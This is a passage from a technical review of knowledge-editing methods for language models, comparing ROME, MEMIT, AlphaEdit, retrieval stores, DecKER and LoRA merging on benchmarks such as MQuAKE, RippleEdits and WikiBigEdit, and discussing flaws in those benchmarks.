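| Anand | Mistral-7B | 1,000, in batches of 100 | MMLU 0.2425 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100, one at a time | GSM8K from 81.9% to 1.1% |
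| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50, one at a time | GSM8K from 77.9% to 0% |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 743, one at a time | efficacy 0% |

Batch size explains part of the disagreement. A thousand edits in batches of 100 change the weights ten times, while 50 single edits change them 50 times. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size on Llama 3 8B in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. MEMIT did best when it wrote all the facts in a single batch, and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. They also split 100 edits into five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially but became less effective as later batches were added, and the later batches were less successful from the start.

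But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues used the same batches on GPT-J and Llama 3, and Anand did the same with Qwen and Mistral. The length of the inserted text doesn't explain the early collapse either, since Chen and colleagues saw it with bare answers, textbook passages and long explanations. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for why some models tolerate MEMIT and others don't, and Anand calls the pattern "idiosyncratic rather than principled".

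The measured damage also depends on the test. After 100 edits, Chen and colleagues' Qwen model could solve almost no mathematics problems, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell only from 80.4% to 77.6%. Anand tested the general ability of the same Qwen model with MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, and with perplexity. The model appeared to hold up, but it might have done worse if it had to write out solutions.

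### AlphaEdit: editing in unused directions

MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on old knowledge and new facts, so it always sacrifices some accuracy on one for the other. AlphaEdit is designed to avoid this trade-off by confining edits to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use.

Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve, which in practice come from a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same. Such a Δ is said to lie in the null space of K₀. To find one, the editor splits K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction. The editor collects the directions with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Û and forms the projection

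P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying any change by P strips out the part that would affect the protected keys, so ΔPK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit then solves

minimize over Δ: ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

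ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-number example, suppose that existing facts use only the direction (1, 0), so P keeps only the second coordinate. If we ignore the term that keeps changes small, AlphaEdit can send (1, 1) to (3, 0) without changing the output for (1, 0), which ROME moved by half the gap. The edit instead changes the output for (0, 1), which is now (2, 0). If existing facts used that direction too, AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

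Real models come close to this crowded case. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, and 100,000 sampled keys can easily span every direction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate even for the sampled facts, and for the rest of the model's knowledge it depends on how representative the sample is. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leakage builds up over a sequence of edits.

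AlphaEdit is still a clear improvement. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, Fang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 98.9% for AlphaEdit and 65.7% for MEMIT. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 99.3% for AlphaEdit. But locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the original experiment, so the edits disturbed facts about similar subjects.

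The term that keeps changes small, rather than the projection, may be what protects the model. Yang and colleagues, who designed FisherEdit, inspected P for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it almost equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold, so P removed only those. Switching the projection off made little difference to efficacy, generalization or locality over most of the range they tested, but changing the weight on the term that keeps changes small made a very large difference. When they lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, locality improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed.

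AlphaEdit seems to work mainly because it keeps its changes small. The evidence comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but their experiment is simple and the result is clear. FisherEdit builds on this idea by penalizing changes most heavily in the weights that most affect the model's predictions. On Llama 3, it modestly raised locality, from 73.3% to 75.7%, at about the same efficacy.

Small changes still accumulate. Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan tested up to 10,000. Llama 3 8B held up at first, but several of its scores declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refused the right requests also got sharply worse after about 5,000 edits, so factual updates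 can erode safety training too.

Suresh and Hariharan found that efficacy was close to 50% after 5,000 edits in all four models they tested, but after 10,000 edits it was back up to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B. It would be strange for 5,000 more edits to repair a broken model, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and couldn't tell whether the edits or the released code had caused it.

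Other studies also found a general decline. Jung and colleagues saw AlphaEdit's performance drop sharply after about 3,000 single edits. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), a model edited with AlphaEdit solved a simple programming task after 2,000 edits, wrote "less than or equal" where it needed "less than" after 4,000, and produced almost nothing after 10,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the main directions of a Llama 3 weight matrix over 10,000 edits and found that they gradually rotated away from their original positions as the model lost general ability. Another difficulty, described in *EvoEdit* (2025), is that the term for earlier edits grows with every edit and leaves less and less freedom for new ones.

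On some models AlphaEdit fails much earlier. Suresh and Hariharan got only 45% efficacy on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because that model rescales the feed-forward layer's output after the edited matrix. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B in three different orders, using batches of 100. MMLU ended at 0.275, 0.245 and 0.5175, so the order alone determined whether the model was damaged or destroyed. MMLU ended at 0.2275 with batches of 50 and at 0.575 with batches of 200. To save time, Anand estimated the statistics of the keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have hurt AlphaEdit in particular.

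### What remains when the model writes its own answer

Most of the efficacy figures so far come from lenient tests. To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues' *Mirage* study took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used edits to correct the ones a model got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so no damage could accumulate. The six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with the roughly 96% reported in earlier papers.

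The conventional test uses teacher forcing, so a model that would really have begun its answer with "Ruth" still gets credit for predicting "Novak" once the tester has supplied "Peter". The test also ends as soon as the output is as long as the right answer, which hides anything that the model would have added. To see how much each shortcut contributes, Yang and colleagues changed the settings on Llama 3 8B for a sample of 3,000 questions. Their results can be put in sequence:

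| Test conditions, each row adding one change | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| The prompt includes a task instruction | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Feeding the model the right tokens inflated ROME's score by about 8 points and MEMIT's by 12. Cutting off the output inflated them by about 23 and 18 points. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then said that it ended at noon on April 2nd. Some of the points lost when the output isn't cut off therefore come from models that learned the fact but didn't stop after stating it, though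 a user would see the whole answer.

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the average success rate fell to 9.3%. ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2% on any of the three models. A form of fine-tuning did best at 40.5%, but the models then answered few questions about unrelated facts correctly. With GRACE, which stores edits in an add-on memory, the models' unrelated answers stayed unchanged, but they gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

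Jung and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaEdit after a long series of single edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, its efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% when the model generated its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 98.6% and 20.1%.

Locality scores can mislead too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 of the questions that researchers use to check whether unrelated facts survive editing. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answer on only a third of them. With teacher forcing, it predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on questions where it agreed and 37.6% where it disagreed. Because the score is almost the same for known and unknown facts, it can't reveal much about lost knowledge. A model passes the other common test if the old answer is still more probable than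 the new one, even if the model has drifted badly in other ways. In Anand's experiments, three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

### Edited models become worse at judging documents

Anand's main question was whether 1,000 edits change how well a model handles knowledge conflicts about facts that nobody had edited.

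For each question q, Anand took the answer that the unedited model gives from memory, y_mem, and a competing answer, y_alt. Given a passage c, the measure is

M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

Suppose the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but a passage gives it as Lyon. If the model assigns Lyon a probability of 0.2 and Paris 0.6, then M = log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.1. The negative sign means that the model favors the answer from memory. Anand used four passages per question. One agreed with memory, one presented the competing answer as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain falsehood, and one backed that falsehood with a made-up claim to authority. The main tests used 174 facts that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned well, none of which shared a subject with the edits.

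In a pilot with LoRA, the average shift on false passages understated the effect of editing. It was only −2.70, because some facts moved up while others moved down. But the standard deviation of M fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The model had followed some passages and rejected others by wide margins before editing, and it treated them more alike afterward.

To find out whether this does harm, Anand looked at selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident. Anand ranked the model's decisions by margin and calculated the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The area under the curve of these error rates, called AURC, is small when the mistakes are among the least confident decisions. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change the ranking, so it would not change AURC.

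Any change to the weights might have this effect, so Anand also added random noise to the same layers. One version of the noise matched the size of the edits, and others were stronger to show how much harm general damage causes.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Rise in AURC | Spread of margins (1 = unedited) | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 1 | 0.6275 | 9.8 |
| Noise as large as the edits | 0.0054 | 0.98 | 0.6250 | 9.9 |
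| MEMIT | 0.1024 | 0.62 | 0.6050 | 11.5 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 0.1067 | 0.64 | 0.6275 | 29.0 |
| Strongest noise | 0.0876 | not given | 0.3725 | 26.0 |

LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but AURC rose about twenty times as much as it did with noise of the same size. The error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. LoRA made the model rely more on its memory, while MEMIT made it follow documents more readily. Both did about equal harm, and both made the model worse at distinguishing when to rely on memory from when to follow a document.

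The LoRA result is somewhat harder to interpret than the MMLU score suggests, because perplexity tripled. The strongest noise raised perplexity by nearly as much and produced about four-fifths of LoRA's rise in AURC, so general damage to the model's language may account for a good part of that rise. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because perplexity barely rose, and MEMIT narrowed the margins far more than noise that did slightly more damage to MMLU. The effect came from MEMIT's five edited layers acting together, since applying the change to any one of them alone did almost nothing.

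Anand then tested the models with actual retrieval. For every question, the document collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, along with 600 irrelevant documents. The search ran only once, so every version of the model read the same three passages. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, the model answered 47.1% correctly with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT.

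This was a stress test in which all three conflicting documents came up for every question. An ordinary collection would cause far fewer conflicts. The size of the effect is uncertain. On Mistral-7B, the rise in AURC with LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the edits, and a second set of edits, from zsRE, left only 66 facts to test. The measure predicted which edited models would do badly at retrieval, but for MEMIT it could not predict which questions the models would get wrong. Anand tested only two models of about 7 billion parameters each, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on larger ones.

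Even so, the result complicates any plan to edit the weights and also keep a document store. If Calder Foods edits a thousand facts into its model, the assistant may become worse at using the company's documents on subjects that nobody edited. Tests of efficacy and locality, and even MMLU, might not reveal this, so the company would have to test the model on conflicting documents before and after the edits.

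## MQuAKE: whether updated facts are used in reasoning

Most of the tests so far check whether an edited model can state the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a large set of multi-hop questions, which test whether the model can use that fact as a step in answering another question. It also introduced MeLLo, a method that stores the edits in a text memory without changing the weights.

### How MQuAKE builds a question

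MQuAKE uses chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database that links subjects to objects through relations such as "employer". It changes one or more facts in each chain and uses GPT-3.5 to write three versions of the resulting question. A model passes if it answers any of the three correctly.

One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The editor makes two false changes, one to the film and one to a university:

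| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Who employed that person? | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Where is that employer's headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The answer at the middle step changes because the question there is now about a different person, not because that fact was edited. The model has to supply Watt's employer from its existing knowledge, and it reaches Beijing only if it also uses both edits and connects the three facts.

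The counterfactual part of MQuAKE has about 9,000 questions like this one, and most researchers use a subset of 3,000. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 questions about real changes, such as new heads of government, but they depend on only 96 edits.

### MeLLo: checking each step against a memory

MeLLo stores every edit as a sentence, such as "The creator of WALL-E is James Watt". Examples in the prompt show the model how to work through a question in rounds. In each round, the model writes the next sub-question and drafts an answer from its own knowledge. A search program then fetches the stored sentence closest to the sub-question. If that sentence contradicts the draft, the model adopts the stored answer; otherwise it keeps the draft.

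For the WALL-E question, the model would first draft "Andrew Stanton", retrieve the sentence about Watt and change its answer to Watt. Next it would generate the question of who employed Watt and draft "University of Glasgow". The search always returns a sentence, in this case perhaps the one about the university's headquarters, so the model has to determine that the sentence doesn't contradict the draft. In the last round it would draft "Glasgow", retrieve the sentence that gives "Beijing" and change its answer to Beijing.

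Adding an edit takes only one sentence, but every question now takes several rounds of writing and searching.

### The original results

Before any edits, GPT-J correctly answered about 43% of the multi-hop questions. MQuAKE then edited the facts for one question at a time, so that damage from successive edits could not build up. When asked about the edited facts directly, the model gave the new answer for about 91% of those edited with ROME and 97% of those edited with MEMIT. With either method, it correctly answered only about 8% of the multi-hop questions. Prompting it to write out its steps raised this to about 18% for ROME and 12% for MEMIT.

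They also ran MEMIT and MeLLo on the same edits, in groups of different sizes. These are the percentages of multi-hop questions answered correctly when the model wrote out its steps:

| Model | Method | Facts for 1 question edited | Facts for 1,000 questions | Facts for 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-J | MeLLo | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | MeLLo | 69 | 44 | 41 |

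MeLLo's lead on GPT-J is modest except in the largest group. Its high scores came from GPT-3, a far larger model that outsiders could use but not edit, so there are no weight-editing scores on GPT-3 to compare them with.

These models are now obsolete, but weight editors have done no better on somewhat newer ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a corrected version of the 3,000 questions, which involves 2,764 edits. MEMIT scored 6.8% and AlphaEdit 7.0%. AlphaEdit reached 42.0% on the 96 real changes in MQuAKE-T, so the failure is probably due partly to the number of edits or their strangeness.

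### RippleEdits: stating the new fact in the prompt

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test that covers more kinds of ripple effect than chains of facts. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still name Carminowe when the question uses Prince's full name, and it should still know Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, and Prince's mother.

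Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only related facts that the model had known before the edit. Even so, the weight editors' average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Accuracy was lower for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

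Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. In a sample of 200 failures on LLaMA, 71% of the prompting failures were refusals to answer, such as "unknown". Of the ROME failures, 45% were refusals and 34.5% were wrong or unrelated answers.

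The prompt always contained the one relevant fact, so these scores reflect how well a store works when its search never fails. Singh later ran a similar comparison with 100 edits that included newer methods. Retrieval scored far higher than AlphaEdit, with 39.6% against 14.1% on GPT-J and 43.8% against 16.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but more than half of its answers were still wrong.

### Why a weight edit gets lost in a chain

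ROME and MEMIT tie an edit to how certain layers process the subject's name. The WALL-E question includes the film's name, so the first edit may take effect. The University of Glasgow isn't mentioned, so the model has to infer that the question concerns it, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layers.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports evidence for this. When a question only implies a subject, models tend to retrieve facts about it from deeper feed-forward layers than when the question names it. Editing methods mostly change the shallower layers, so the deeper ones can still supply the old fact. This fits Hase and colleagues' view that many layers can contribute to one answer.

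Writing out the reasoning steps helped only slightly in the original tests, and it made results worse in a recent reasoning model. This suggests that depth is not the whole problem, because once the model had written "University of Glasgow", it could look up the edited fact in the usual way. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with AlphaEdit and asked it direct questions about the edited MQuAKE facts, with no chain to follow. The model gave the new answer 97.6% of the time when it answered at once and 35.5% when it reasoned first.

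One cause is that a model can reject a strange fact while reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained a model on the claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled this claim while reasoning, called it "fictional" and went back to its earlier knowledge. But that can't be the main cause everywhere, because AlphaEdit's success also fell from 96.5% to 17.5% on a set of realistic updates, such as new chief executives. The edits may depend on the answer coming straight after the question, as it does when the editing method calculates them.

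Edits can also damage the model's reasoning. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning about images. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of the model's outputs had its usual format for reasoning and answers. Tests with teacher forcing didn't reveal this, because the model doesn't write any reasoning in them.

### How a store fails

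With MeLLo, the model must split the question correctly, the search must find the right sentence, and the model must correctly judge whether that sentence applies. Errors accumulate over the steps, so if each hop has a 90% chance of being right, a four-hop chain has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues) describes this as a general weakness of methods that reason along a chain.

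Moving facts to a separate store doesn't help if the model can't use it, and small models often can't follow MeLLo's procedure. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MeLLo scored 11.0% on Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, worse than MEMIT's 6.6%.

A seemingly small design decision can matter just as much. Singh's first program for multi-hop questions looked up every hop in the store of edits and gave up if it found nothing. Most chains in the test contained only one edited fact, so the program failed on the unedited facts, which weren't in the store. It scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% for asking the model the whole question at once. Singh then let the model answer from its own knowledge whenever the search found nothing, and accuracy rose to 47.5%.

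### DecKER: planning before looking anything up

Wang and colleagues found that a new fact in the prompt can disturb the model's plan for answering a question, even though the plan shouldn't depend on the fact. For example, the WALL-E question requires the same three relations (creator, employer, headquarters) whether the creator is Stanton or Watt.

They tested this with 300 MQuAKE questions and Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered each question once with the original facts and once with the edited ones. GPT-4o-mini then listed the relations that the model had used each time. For two lists of lengths n and m, the similarity is

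similarity = [Σᵢ sim(rᵢ, r′ᵢ)] / max(n, m)

where the sum runs over the positions that both lists have, and sim measures how close two relations are in meaning. If the model goes from creator to employer to headquarters before the edit, but stops at the employer afterwards, the score is at most 2/3.

A method that left the plan unchanged would score close to 1, but none of the four methods tested scored above 0.65. MEMIT scored lowest. MeLLo and two other methods that supply facts in the prompt also scored poorly, even though they don't change any weights. Typically, the model detected that a supplied fact contradicted one in its weights and tried to resolve the conflict instead of moving to the next hop. The old fact in the weights can therefore disrupt the reasoning even after the store has supplied the right one.

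Their remedy, DecKER, makes the model write the whole plan before it sees any edits. The plan has blanks in place of names, each with a type:

- The creator of WALL-E is A (a person).
- The employer of A is B (an organization).
- The headquarters of B is in C (a city).

DecKER fills the blanks in order. For each line, it searches the stored edits and accepts the best match if its score is high and well above the runner-up's. If the match fails both tests, DecKER treats the line as unedited and the model fills the blank from its weights. If the match passes only one test, DecKER uses the model to determine whether the edit applies. A fuller version generates six plans, keeps the three with the highest model confidence during generation, and chooses the answer whose names best fit the expected types.

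| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MeLLo | DecKER (six plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not tested | not tested | 1.2 | 56.6 |

DecKER scores far higher than MeLLo, but MeLLo is a weak baseline on these models. RAE, which retrieves from a graph of linked facts, scored 54.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, close to DecKER's score, but it took over 24 seconds per question, while DecKER was much faster. RAE's graph also limits which relations the model can follow, so its result supports the idea that keeping the plan stable is important.

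DecKER can't prevent every conflict of this kind. Huang and colleagues gave Vision-R1 new facts in its prompt and asked about a different photograph of the same subject. The model gave a correct answer based on the new fact 57.2% of the time when the image was compatible with that fact, and 10.8% of the time when the image contradicted it.

### Faults in the tests

MQuAKE contains many errors. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that when the edits for all 3,000 questions in the usual subset are applied together, some of them change the correct answers to other questions, which makes 998 of the expected answers wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, confirmed that number and also found 672 questions in which all three wordings leave out part of the chain. For example, one question is meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every wording asks for Mohler's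 own religion. Two of the edits also contradict each other, with one naming Nintendo as the maker of the Ford Mustang and the other naming Fiat.

The conflicts make scores for 3,000 simultaneous edits unreliable. They don't arise when researchers edit the facts for one question at a time, and the weight editors also failed that test. The incomplete questions affect both settings, but 672 of 3,000 is too few to explain scores near 8%. The main finding about weight editors is therefore still valid. MQuAKE's creators corrected the subset in 2024, and Wang and colleagues used the corrected version.

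A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter score that counts an answer only if every intermediate step is correct. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) object that MQuAKE's questions are too simple, because each step has one answer and each edit replaces one name with another. Their own test includes questions such as which filming locations two films share, after an edit adds locations to one of them. MeLLo scored 39.5% on this test with GPT-4o-mini and 3.8% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

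Singh raises a more basic objection, that benchmarks may not reward a system for judging correctly when a stored edit applies. A system that keeps edits outside the weights must make this judgment for every question. Singh tried three options on each of 1,689 questions from MQuAKE, CounterFact and WikiUpdate: repeating the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved text, or ignoring the store. A perfect chooser, which always picks an option that works if there is one, scored 78.74%. A fixed rule that never ignores the store scored the same, so ignoring the store was never the only correct choice.

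Every question in these tests asks for a fact that an edit has changed, so a system that applies edits everywhere loses nothing. In practice, most questions have nothing to do with any update, and such a system could do great harm. Zhong and colleagues found that existing methods often retrieve irrelevant edits when a step needs an unedited fact. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for about half the questions, ignoring the store became the only correct choice for 52 of them, and the perfect chooser gained 4.2 points over the fixed rule. Because this test was artificial, it doesn't show how often real systems would make the wrong choice.

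Deciding when to ignore the store matters within a chain of hops, since Singh's own multi-hop program failed on unedited hops. MQuAKE can therefore test whether a system ignores the store at the right points within a question, but not whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

### Training a model to reason with new facts

Gao and colleagues accept that models often fail to reason with facts edited into their weights, but they attribute this to how editors train the model. Training on "The chief executive of Calder Foods is Peter Novak" rewards the model for repeating the sentence. Their method instead trains the model on questions that it can answer only by using the fact.

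They first write a short background story, such as a news report on how Novak came to replace Amsel. The model then proposes facts it already knows about Calder Foods, such as its slogan, and combines them with the new one: "What is the slogan of the company that Peter Novak runs?" A copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. The student usually has to answer without it, and training adjusts the student to reduce

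KL( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

where q is the question, c the story and r the response. The divergence is small when the student responds as if it had read the story. The student's changes sit in a LoRA adapter, and it needs no store when it answers.

Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B with MQuAKE's false facts and with a new set of realistic updates about invented people. The table gives accuracy when the model reasons before answering. For the teacher-student methods, the MQuAKE figures come from students that learned the teacher's written reasoning, and the figures for realistic updates come from students that learned only its final answers.

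| Method | MQuAKE, edited fact | MQuAKE, multi-hop | Realistic updates, edited fact | Realistic updates, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 35.5 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 99.3 | 27.1 | 96.5 | 83.5 |
| Teacher-student, direct questions | 99.4 | 60.8 | 98.2 | 92.0 |
| Teacher-student, multi-hop questions | 97.9 | 83.0 | 98.2 | 94.4 |

Knowledge in the weights can support reasoning, and the poor results of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't mean that every kind of weight update fails. For realistic updates, even ordinary fine-tuning did far better than AlphaEdit. Multi-hop training helped most with MQuAKE's implausible facts and with questions that combine two or three realistic updates. On those combined questions, it scored 99.0%, compared with 37.5% for fine-tuning.

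The stories mattered too. When Gao and colleagues used bare statements instead, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to accept a fact that conflicted with the real world, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

These scores can't be compared directly with DecKER's 59.0%, because Gao and colleagues used a larger model and excluded the questions it couldn't answer before editing. Their method needs a story, a set of questions and answers, and further training for each update, while a store needs only one new sentence. When they trained on the edits in five successive batches, accuracy on the earlier batches fell modestly. MMLU scores didn't fall, but accuracy on neighbouring facts in MQuAKE fell from 96.5% to 87.1%. Gao and colleagues noticed that the trained models sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong, so weight updates, like stores, need to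 be tested on questions that no edit applies to.

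## WikiBigEdit: half a million real updates, and what each method costs

The tests so far involved at most about 10,000 edits, and many of the inserted facts were false. Keeping a general assistant up to date takes far more updates, and the facts have to be true. To imitate this situation, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs taken from five months of changes to Wikidata. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, they used it to compare weight editors with ordinary fine-tuning and with retrieval.

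### From Wikidata changes to questions

Thede and colleagues downloaded snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and compared each one with the one before. Every fact that was new or different became a candidate update. They dropped circular facts, facts with names in non-Roman scripts or names of more than five words, and facts whose relations had several correct answers. GPT-3.5 turned the remaining facts into questions. These form eight batches, ranging from 26,790 questions for the first three weeks of February to 121,754 for April.

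GPT-4o-mini then reworded each question and rewrote it in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. To test locality, the researchers paired updates with similar facts that had not changed. For multi-hop questions, they joined two updates that share a middle term. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, so a model should be able to say who makes the product that podcasts are named after. There are about 18,000 multi-hop questions, twice as many as in the counterfactual part of MQuAKE, though Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, object that only 3.6% of the data has one.

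Wikidata sometimes changes because somebody adds an old fact, not because the world has changed. For example, WikiBigEdit includes a question about who the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor was, presumably because somebody had just entered the answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can add obscure old facts as well as replace outdated ones.

### Accuracy over the eight batches

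On Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of the weight editors ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within about 250 updates, less than 1% of the first batch. Thede and colleagues then tried giving MEMIT more facts at a time. When it wrote 10,000 facts in a single calculation, the model didn't collapse, but it answered fewer of the update questions correctly than before the edit. With 1,000 or 5,000 facts at a time, MEMIT wrote the first group well, but the model collapsed after later groups. The team did not test AlphaEdit, which also deteriorates over several thousand edits.

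WISE keeps its edits in an extra set of weights and chooses between these and the original weights for each input. Its accuracy matched RAG's for the first 500 updates, then fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000. A likely reason is that WISE often chooses the wrong weights. In a study by He and colleagues on another dataset, it sent only about 30% of tokens to the right set.

Fine-tuning with LoRA lasted much longer. Thede and colleagues trained a small adapter for ten passes over each batch, and this worked fairly well for the first 100,000 updates. After that, accuracy sank towards its starting level or below. They got better results by averaging the weights after every batch:

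w_merged = 0.75 · w_base + 0.25 · w_trained

Merging keeps only a quarter of the change that training made. The model learns each batch less thoroughly, but it forgets little of the earlier ones. Merging overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates.

For RAG, they stored every update as a question with its answer. When a test question came in, the system found the two stored questions closest to it in meaning and put them in the prompt with their answers. These are the average accuracies for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, over all eight batches:

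| Method | Update questions | Reworded | In character | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| RAG | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |

RAG's 97.1% on the update questions is unsurprising, because the store contained those exact questions. On the reworded questions, which are a fairer test, RAG still beat merging by 26 points. But its accuracy on reworded questions from older batches fell as the store grew, which Thede and colleagues attribute to irrelevant entries interfering.

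The unedited models score only 45.0 for locality, so here too the score must measure agreement with reference answers. RAG and merging both raised it by about ten points, although the updates didn't include the facts used to test locality. Perhaps both methods showed the models what form their answers should take. If so, this also explains some of merging's 18-point gain on the update questions, and the gain overstates how many new facts the models learned.

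On multi-hop questions, RAG did barely better than merging. The search found the first of the two facts less than half the time and both only 10% of the time. The question about podcasts doesn't mention the iPod, so a single search is unlikely to retrieve the fact about who makes it. Even when both facts were in the prompt, the models did little better than with the first one alone. MeLLo and DecKER, the methods from the previous section, search separately for each hop, which deals with the missing name but makes every answer slower.

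RAG roughly doubled the time of a forward pass (the computation that turns an input into a prediction) because of the search and the longer prompt. LoRA added almost no time. So an owner who can't accept slower answers would do better with LoRA and merging than with any of the specialized editors that Thede and colleagues tested.

### Checking whether a stored fact applies

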